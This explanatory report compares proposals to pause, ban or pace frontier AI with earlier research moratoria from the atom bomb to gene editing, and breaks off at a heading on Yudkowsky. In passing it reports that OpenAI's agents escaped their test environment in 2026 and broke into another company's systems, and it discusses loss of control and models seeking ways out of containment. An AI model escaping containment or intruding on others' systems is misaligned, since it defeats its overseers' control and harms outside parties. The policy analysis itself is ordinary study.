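# Pausing or banning AI development when safety questions go unanswered

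## What a pause, a ban and a slowdown would each stop

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and AI companies have proposed slowing, pausing or banning the development of frontier AI. The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and carry out long tasks on a computer. Most of the proposals would not affect an AI that only steers a car.

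The central argument is that developers of frontier AI must answer certain safety questions before they go further, and that poor answers are a reason to stop.

The unanswered safety questions concern several risks. Loss of control means AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Some researchers think this could end in human extinction. Misuse means people use AI for attacks, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid. Economic disruption means AI takes over work faster than workers and governments can adjust. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) adds extreme concentration of power and war set off by an AI arms race.

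People dispute how large these risks are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. Some people reject the danger outright, and Carlsmith grants in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that anyone who finds loss of control a silly worry will also find costly efforts to prevent it silly. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will replace those that AI takes over.

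### From chips to public release

Building a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Analysts measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

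A developer first needs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which are made in a few dozen advanced factories and housed in data centres. The developer then starts the main training run, called pre-training. For weeks or months, the chips process text, images and other data, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce its mistakes. Engineers don't program the model's abilities line by line, and some of those abilities surprise them.

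In post-training, developers refine the raw model by rewarding good outputs, penalising bad ones and training it to work through problems in steps. They test it for usefulness and for dangerous abilities. The company's staff may then use the model, often as a programmer or research assistant, before any customer sees it. If the company releases the model publicly, it can offer access through an app or a paid connection that it controls, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, in which case nobody can recall the copies that others have made.

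A halt could apply at any of these stages, and the choice of stage decides what carries on.

Chip supply is the earliest stage at which AI development could be restricted. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, which rival states could check with satellite images and electricity readings. Existing chips would still work, so companies could keep training at roughly their present scale. Data centre construction could also be restricted at this early stage. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI.

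Many proposals set a compute threshold, a limit stated in FLOP, and forbid or restrict any training run above it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the machinery for enforcing such a limit a "Compute Pause Button". The limit rests on a rule of thumb, stated in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that total computation is a good proxy for how powerful a model is. The proxy is rough, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records disagreement about whether to count only pre-training compute or also the compute used for post-training and for running the model. A threshold that counts only pre-training would miss a model that gained most of its new ability afterwards.

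Research on new methods is a separate target because better methods make any fixed compute limit less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²⁴ a little over four years later. They would therefore prohibit research that leads to more capable general models, although they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

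How companies use their models internally matters because AI already does much of the work of building AI. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If models begin to design their own more capable successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, progress could speed up sharply while the public sees only older models. One proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after training a model before using it for AI research.

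Halting only the public release of a model stops the least. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Customers lose access under such an order, but unless it goes further, the developer may still train the next model and use the current one in-house.

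The right stage also depends on whether a dangerous model already exists. Barnett and colleagues treat limits on training separately from limits on inference (running a trained model). A rule against new training doesn't restrict the use of a dangerous model that has already been trained. Authorities would have to control where that model runs and what it does. Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive measures, which is one of their main reasons for wanting to stop early.

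### Pause, ban and pacing

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to a defined activity, such as training stronger models. It ends on a set date or when someone meets an exit condition, which is what must be shown or done before a halt is lifted. A ban, or prohibition, has no end date but may still have an exit condition.

A pause is hard to distinguish from a ban, since it lasts as long as a ban if nobody can meet its condition. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, quoted in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public support. A single law can also contain both a ban and a pause. The bill summarised in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban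 superintelligence and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place.

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all mental tasks, but exact definitions vary, and the definition determines what a ban covers. Scher and colleagues define it as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A ban using Sanders and Casar's definition could well cover an AI about as good as a capable person at most office work, while one using Scher and colleagues' definition would not.

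Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping training altogether. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggests doing it by dividing up each company's compute. A company might have to spend at least 70% on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. If the government raised the customers' share to 100%, frontier training would end, and the same rule would amount to a pause. (The group itself uses "pacing" more broadly and counts a temporary pause as its simplest form.)

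A compute threshold alone is harder to label. Nobody may train above the line, as in a pause, but without limits on research the threshold is in practice closer to pacing. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that development would continue even under a limit lower than the compute companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models below it.

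### Four features for comparing proposals

Readers can better understand what a proposal would do by looking at what it stops, whom it binds, what starts the halt and what ends it. They can learn little of this from the label "pause", "ban" or "slowdown" alone.

Proposals can differ widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would take effect once the United States, China and other states agreed to it. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous.

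What each proposal would stop depends partly on the stage of AI development it covers and partly on its exemptions. The six-month pause would not have affected systems already on the market or most AI research. The treaty would also let people keep using existing models, but it would limit training to about a hundredth of the computing power that the largest runs of 2025 probably used, so new models of the size companies were already building would be illegal.

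Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by one actor from restraint by several together. A company with a lead over its rivals can slow down on its own and use the lead for safety work, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Neither step needs anyone else's agreement, but the rivals keep going, so the company gains only as much time as its lead gave it, and the risk from everyone else remains. Collective restraint can cover the companies in one country through a law, or several countries through a treaty. It can also be voluntary, as in a call published by the New York State Assembly (2026) for frontier companies to negotiate a shared pacing framework that third parties can verify.

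A halt can start immediately, as in the 2023 letter, or wait for a trigger. The trigger can be an event. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into another company's systems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The trigger can also be a level of capability. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at about the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, but its members disagree about whether it should begin earlier. Other proposals leave the start open. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

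How a halt ends has received the least attention. Finke distinguishes relaxing a halt, for example by raising the compute limit a step at a time, from terminating it. The conditions he considers for either include:

- a fixed period, after which the parties vote on an extension
- agreement among experts that the risk has fallen far enough
- measurable progress in safety research and in society's readiness
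- a later decision, in which the parties start the halt first and a new body proposes the exit conditions while it runs

He also considers having no condition at all, and a right for any single state to withdraw after extraordinary events.

Finke judges these options partly by accuracy (whether the condition tracks the actual danger) and partly by verifiability (whether everyone can tell it has been met). The two tend to conflict. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but the date carries no information about safety. Progress in safety research tracks the danger much more closely, but the parties could argue for years over whether there has been enough of it, and companies with money at stake would have every reason to argue that there has.

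If the safety questions are still open on the date a halt is due to end, the halt lapses unless its supporters win an extension. A halt with a safety condition instead of an end date continues until developers, or someone else, can show that the condition holds. Choosing between them therefore sets the burden of proof, meaning who must produce evidence and who wins if nobody does.

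## Research moratoria before AI, from the atom bomb to gene editing

Scientists have faced unanswered safety questions about their own work several times since 1942. The physicists building the atom bomb kept working while they calculated the risk. Molecular biologists paused certain experiments for seven months in 1974 and 1975. Influenza researchers paused some of their work for a year, and the US government later withheld funding from similar work for three years. Geneticists broadly agreed not to start pregnancies with edited embryos, but one researcher in China did so anyway.

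People on both sides of the AI debate cite these cases, often loosely. The details that matter are who had to answer the safety question, who had to accept the answer (sometimes the same person), and why the work resumed or continued.

### Could an atom bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 about eight physicists were working at Berkeley on the theory of an atom bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the heated air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

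Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints an account Hans Bethe gave in 1991 of how physicists examined whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, did a calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", which soon satisfied Teller and Oppenheimer. Emil Konopinski later did a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos.

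Work on the bomb continued while Compton and Oppenheimer tried to quantify the risk, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Only a detonation could ignite the air, and the first one, the Trinity test of July 1945, was three years away. Until then, they could design the bomb and refine the calculation without running that risk.

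In a 1946 report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, three Manhattan Project scientists, including Teller, analyzed whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen adds to hot air with the energy lost through radiation. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and a fire could sustain itself only if that ratio fell below one. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the most dangerous plausible value. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The lowest safety factor was about 1.6, at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, which no bomb then under consideration could produce in enough air. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

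That report came a year after Trinity, so it can't show exactly what the physicists had written down by the day of the test. Bethe maintained that they had settled the matter beforehand, though his public statements became more certain over the years. Time quoted him telling a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Bethe (1946) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the concern was "very well taken" and needed detailed examination. By 1976 he called ignition "simply impossible".

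The evidence that the project had a numerical risk limit is much weaker. In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck published a conversation with Compton. By her account, he would have abandoned the bomb if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. (Horgan mistakenly gives the figure as one in three million.) Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and later said that Compton had never seen the calculations. The 1946 report supports Bethe. It compares energy gains with energy losses and contains no probability, so nobody could have compared its result with a limit of three in a million.

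The people who answered the question were also building the bomb, and secrecy kept almost everyone else from checking their answer. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning physicist outside the field, raised a similar worry in 1946 about a planned underwater test. He wrote that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. His letter reached the general in charge but had no clear effect, and the test took place that summer.

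### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who ran the course, wanted the experiment stopped at once because the bacteria might escape and spread cancer-causing genes. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz dropped her plan. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he also held off because he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe.

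The question became urgent in 1973, when Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others showed that bacteria would copy foreign genes, including a frog's. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) recalled fears of new plagues, changes to human evolution and irreversible damage to the environment.

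On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published their answer in *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already carry
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria

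The committee asked only for caution about joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and it didn't restrict the rest of the field. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate methods for preventing the molecules from spreading. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". So the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to go ahead, even though no one was known to have been harmed and there was hardly any data.

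Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the later meeting, asked how anyone could find out what the danger really was without experimenting and so taking some risk. *Trust in Science*, which compares this episode with the later debate on gene editing, quotes him. An AI developer who needs a dangerous model to study dangerous models has much the same problem.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and military use. That limited the discussion to laboratory hazards, which scientists felt able to handle. Critics have complained ever since that this shut out everyone else with a stake in the matter.

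Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, conceded that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate and that little was known about how laboratory bacteria fared outside the laboratory. The halt ended because there was a way to stop the molecules spreading, which was the other half of the exit condition. Most experiments could go ahead, provided that the containment matched the estimated risk as closely as possible.

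They set four levels of risk. Minimal-risk work required lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. High-risk work required airlocks, showers on the way out, and safety cabinets that burned or finely filtered their exhaust air. Moving DNA between bacteria that already swap genes in nature counted as minimal risk. DNA from mammals might carry hidden viruses, so cloning it required a moderate-risk laboratory and bacteria that could barely multiply outside the laboratory.

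These "disarmed" bacteria did much to make agreement possible. Participants expected them to improve safety by many orders of magnitude, although the strains were still being developed at the time of the meeting. A few experiments remained off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that make something harmful. Some prominent scientists thought even this agreement was too restrictive. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, Cohen, and Joshua Lederberg all voted against the organisers' statement, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015).

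The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines over the next sixteen months. NIH (1976) released them on 23 June 1976 and described them as stricter than Asilomar's. Laboratories had to meet one of four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, on average only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

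At first the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Other federal agencies later imposed them on the scientists they funded, but privately funded companies could legally ignore them. Congress considered bills to close this gap but passed none.

### Who broke the rules, and what the delay cost

Grace and the National Library of Medicine both say everyone complied with the voluntary halt, although nobody could legally enforce it. It lasted only seven months, however, at a time when commercial competition had hardly begun.

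The race was already affecting behaviour during the moratorium. In November 1974, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. They had only agreed to put off certain experiments, so this broke no promise, but it embarrassed colleagues who were publicly urging caution. Cohen later defended the patent as a safety measure, because Stanford could require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology during the commercial races that followed.

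The best-documented breach came in early 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy) that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. He apparently thought approval was enough. His group discovered the mistake on 4 February and kept working with the clones for weeks before destroying them. The public learned of the breach only after rumours had spread. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists had wondered how the group finished so fast when a Harvard team under the same rules was taking much longer. An observer in Boyer's laboratory found that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

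Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded in 1976, found a legal way around the guidelines. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one. The company instead had chemists build the gene from scratch, which avoided the rules on natural animal DNA. The chemists did not have to handle unknown fragments of animal DNA, the main worry behind those rules. The guidelines therefore pushed Genentech towards an arguably safer method, even if safety wasn't the motive.

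Few measurements exist of how much these restrictions slowed research. The National Library of Medicine's history concludes that the moratorium slowed progress briefly but does not quantify the delay. The Harvard team's slower pace is anecdotal evidence from one race. For a rough sense of scale, Genentech announced in 1978 that it had made human insulin in bacteria, and US regulators approved it in 1982, eight years after the Berg letter. Scientists went on to do millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health, and NIH gradually relaxed the rules. In hindsight the halt protected people from very little, although nobody could have known that in 1974.

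### Bird flu that spreads through the air

The next moratorium began after the most alarming experiments were finished. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics asked whether that knowledge was worth the risk that the virus would escape or that somebody would copy the method.

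In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits and to let governments work out rules. The pause lasted a year. During it, Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers were both published in full, after a US advisory board dropped its initial objection to releasing the details. In January 2013 forty researchers declared the pause over for countries that had settled their safety rules, and told anyone in the United States or with US funding to wait for American rules. The pause ended because of new policies and a year of public discussion, although the danger was no better measured than before.

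After a series of accidents at its own laboratories in 2014, including one that may have exposed staff to live anthrax, the US government stopped new funding that October for some gain-of-function research (experiments that give a germ new abilities). The pause covered work that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The government asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop such work voluntarily. Francis Collins, then the NIH director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had let ten of them resume as exceptions. Some of the exceptions were for work on MERS, which was killing people at the time.

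Expert estimates of the risk differed by a factor of millions. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier responded with an estimate that an escape leading to spread would happen at his own laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differed mostly because the researchers disagreed about how far accident records from other laboratories applied to Fouchier's and how much each extra precaution helped. The pause might still be in force if officials had required agreement on the risk before lifting it.

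In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause. In its place, the health department began sending proposals to create enhanced potential pandemic viruses to a review panel before funding them. Applicants had to show that the benefits justified the risk and that no safer experiment would answer the same question. The weak point was that the funding agency decided which proposals needed review, and only a handful reached the panel in its first years.

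The fiercest dispute about compliance also concerned the definition of the research covered by the pause. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments that EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH required EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times better than the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly when infected mice became sicker than expected. EcoHealth disputed this. In either case, NIH relied on EcoHealth to notice and report such results.

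In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern such as China. The order also suspended other federally funded work of that kind until the White House science office wrote a replacement policy, which was due within 120 days. If the office misses that deadline, the suspension continues until the policy is finished. Like the 2014 pause, the suspension works through federal grants. For privately funded work, the order only asked officials to draw up a strategy.

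### Babies from edited embryos

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it cheap to edit human embryos. A child who grows from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations, so the practice is called heritable or germline editing.

In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, with Baltimore as chair. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing to create a child until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Laboratories could still edit embryos for research if they did not start a pregnancy. The organisers did not say which society had to reach a consensus or who would judge whether it had.

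He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, and twin girls were born in 2018. Doctors already had reliable ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching his child, so the girls ran the risks of editing for very little medical benefit. That November, journalists uncovered the project and He announced the births. Several American scientists had known of his plans or of the pregnancy, but none publicly raised concerns. By the time a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, a third child had been born.

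In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, Berg among them, called in *Nature* for a firmer halt. They proposed that nations commit to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, any country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and judged that its own people broadly agreed. This exit condition was easier to apply because each country would judge consensus at home. The signatories also accepted that countries would eventually adopt different policies. Baltimore and Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, did not sign, and preferred strict regulation to a formal moratorium.

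No treaty followed, but many countries prohibit the practice in national law. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had relevant policies. Of those, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so since 2015. The three children born from He Jiankui's experiments are still the only publicly confirmed births from edited embryos.

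Commercial pressure for heritable gene editing has come late. In 2025 a San Francisco start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million for research into it. Earlier that year, three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies had called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | Who had to hold back | Money at stake | Who controlled the funding | How a breach would come to light | What let the work go on |
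|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | One secret project | None, but a war to win | US government | No one outside could check | A calculation |
| Recombinant DNA | Perhaps a few hundred scientists | Little in 1974, a lot by 1977 | Mostly NIH | Rumour and colleagues' suspicion | Containment matched to estimated risk |
| Flu transmission | A few dozen laboratories | Little | Mostly governments | Grant reports and published papers | New rules and case-by-case review |
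| Heritable editing | Any capable fertility laboratory | Little until recently | Mixed, some of it private | Births, leaks and announcements | Still halted |
| Frontier AI | A few leading companies, with others close behind | Very large | Investors and customers | Chips and power use reveal large training runs, but not new methods | Differs by proposal |

An AI pause looks fairly easy to coordinate if judged only by the number of actors. When the Future of Life Institute defended its 2023 call for a pause, it stressed that only "a very small pool of actors" could train models beyond GPT-4. Far more people could splice genes in 1974, but they were mostly academics who knew one another, and a signature from Watson or Berg carried weight. AI companies compete for customers and staff, and some answer to rival governments. The number of actors also grows as training gets cheaper, and a pause alone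 would not stop that.

Profit is the largest difference between the 1974 moratorium and a pause in AI. Biologists who stopped in 1974 risked losing credit for a discovery. By 1977 there was an insulin market to win, and researchers at one of the leading laboratories had broken the rules and kept working after they knew they had. A pause in AI would start with profits already at stake, as they were in 1977.

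Control of funding supports the same conclusion. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, without a new law. Frontier AI companies get their money from investment and sales, so a government that wants to stop them needs a law, an export control or control over the supply of chips.

President Bush's 2001 restriction on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research suggests that even control over grants works only partly. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared later publications with those in a similar young field and found that American output fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in the first two or three years. Researchers at elite universities, and those with partners abroad, then made up much of it. The restriction delayed American research, mainly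 for scientists who had no other source of money.

Violations of a moratorium may be easier to detect in AI than in biology. Ullrich's plasmid fitted in a test tube, and He Jiankui's patients looked like any other couples at a fertility clinic. A training run on tens of thousands of chips draws enough electricity for outsiders to notice, and inspectors could borrow methods from arms control. But this applies only to big training runs. It is much harder to detect an engineer finding a more efficient training method, or a company using an existing model to do its own research.

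The condition for ending a moratorium is harder to meet for AI than it was at Asilomar. Biologists could resume their experiments without knowing the risk because they could contain them, and they could test whether weakened bacteria survived. The nearest equivalent for AI is to run a model in a restricted computer environment, but a capable model may look for ways out, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Containment also conflicts with commercial use, because people want to use these models on the open internet. In 1975, no commercial use of laboratory bacteria required releasing them.

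The atmospheric calculation had the clearest exit condition because the answer depended on one well-understood ratio, and the physicists could assume the worst wherever they lacked data. Nobody has a comparable calculation for whether an AI system will stay under human control. The dangerous act was also a single event on a known date, whereas some of the risk from AI may arise during training or internal use, before anybody formally decides to release anything.

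### Does Asilomar show that an AI pause can work?

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited Asilomar as a precedent, arguing that stepping back had built trust and then sped up the science. The case supports part of this argument and shows that a voluntary research pause is possible. In 1974 leading scientists stopped promising work because it might be dangerous, and rivals in other countries stopped too. The field flourished afterwards.

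It is harder to show that the moratorium sped up the technology's development, because nobody can test how the 1970s would have gone without it. Berg later credited early caution with some of the technology's success, but he had an obvious interest in that view. The guidelines probably did calm the public and help to prevent tougher laws.

In a comparison written for an AI safety institute, Grace asked whether recombinant DNA had the features that make AI safety work look unpromising. She judged the two risks about equally speculative and hard to evaluate. But she thought the biological danger was less novel, since people already knew how to handle infectious organisms, and that leading scientists in the field gave more support to efforts to address it. The difference in scientists' support has narrowed. In 2015 AI researchers rarely led efforts on AI risk, but prominent ones have since signed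 calls for a pause or a ban. The difference in novelty and the commercial difference remain.

Asilomar is decent evidence that scientists can keep to a short, narrow, voluntary halt when they depend on one public funder and have safer methods available. It is much weaker evidence about a long halt among companies. The 1977 breach is a better guide to that case, and it suggests that a pause on AI would need outside checks from the first day.

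### Has anyone ever held back a valuable technology?

Governments have effectively banned some useful and profitable technologies in modern times. This contradicts the broad claim that nobody has ever done so with a powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology, and that an AI halt is therefore hopeless. Governments phased out CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, although they were useful and profitable. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, and no one has credibly shown that it has happened. Heritable gene editing has stayed almost entirely out of clinics for a decade after it became technically possible.

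Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that these were easy cases. CFC makers could sell substitutes. Cloning and heritable editing offer most families little beyond existing fertility treatment, and a country that bans them gives up no military advantage and very little income. Governments have shown less restraint when they expected a decisive advantage. The Manhattan Project did not slow down for the ignition question, because its leaders thought Germany might win. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no provision for inspections, and then ran an enormous secret programme to make biological weapons.

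That narrower version is a serious objection to an AI halt, since many officials and executives do expect AI to bring a decisive advantage. But it depends on that belief, which could change. If they came to think that even the first country to build superintelligence would lose control of it, they would have much less reason to race. The numbers in Compton's reported remark to Buck may be inaccurate, but in it he distinguishes defeat from a catastrophe for everyone, saying he would rather have accepted "the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind.

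## The 2023 pause letter and the objections that a pause would backfire

In 2022, most people who feared that advanced AI might wipe out humanity were trying to make it safe, and few were trying to slow it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) thought they held the two strategies to different standards. They put huge effort into alignment (getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people intend) even though it was extremely difficult, but dismissed a slowdown because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

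Grace counted three things as slowing down: lowering the general pace of progress, moving researchers and money to less dangerous work, and halting a category of work until people had good reason to think it safe. She didn't think any of this was radical, because governments and scientists already hold back many valuable technologies, including recombinant DNA, nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. US regulators also banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

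She thought a big effort could be worth making even if it delayed AI by only a couple of years, because safety research would continue in the meantime and public opinion or relations between countries might change. She leaned towards slowing down, and was more confident that nobody had good grounds for dismissing the idea without thinking about it.

### Six months for systems stronger than GPT-4

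Three months later the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause of at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and all the key actors had to take part. If companies couldn't arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

Developers and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies would turn their research towards making existing models more accurate, robust and easier to interpret. They would also work with policymakers to speed up the creation of new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated content, liability for harm caused by AI and public funding for safety research.

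The letter placed the burden of proof on developers, who were to build powerful systems only once there was well-justified confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. The words "at least" left room for a longer halt, but the letter set no condition for ending the pause, such as finished protocols. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would build political will for them. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter didn't explain how anyone would verify a pause.

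The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The first list had more than 1,100 names, and the count eventually passed 31,000. Some of the early names were false because the letter leaked before its planned release and pranksters added people who had never seen it. Some of the real signatories disagreed with parts of the letter.

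No company paused. A reader's update on *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a forum copy of the letter, reported that Musk had started a new AI company, X.AI, by 14 April. That didn't breach the letter, since a new company has no model stronger than GPT-4 to stop training, but it suggests he didn't expect a halt. When the six months ran out, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, complained that companies were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down.

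The letter did better at drawing attention. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he had supported it to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. By then the US Congress had held hearings on large-scale AI risks and the EU had strengthened its draft AI law. It is hard to tell how much of that the letter caused, because GPT-4 was also alarming people then. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed, saw a lot of talk but no new laws and no major company committed to being open about its training data.

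### Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite shutdown

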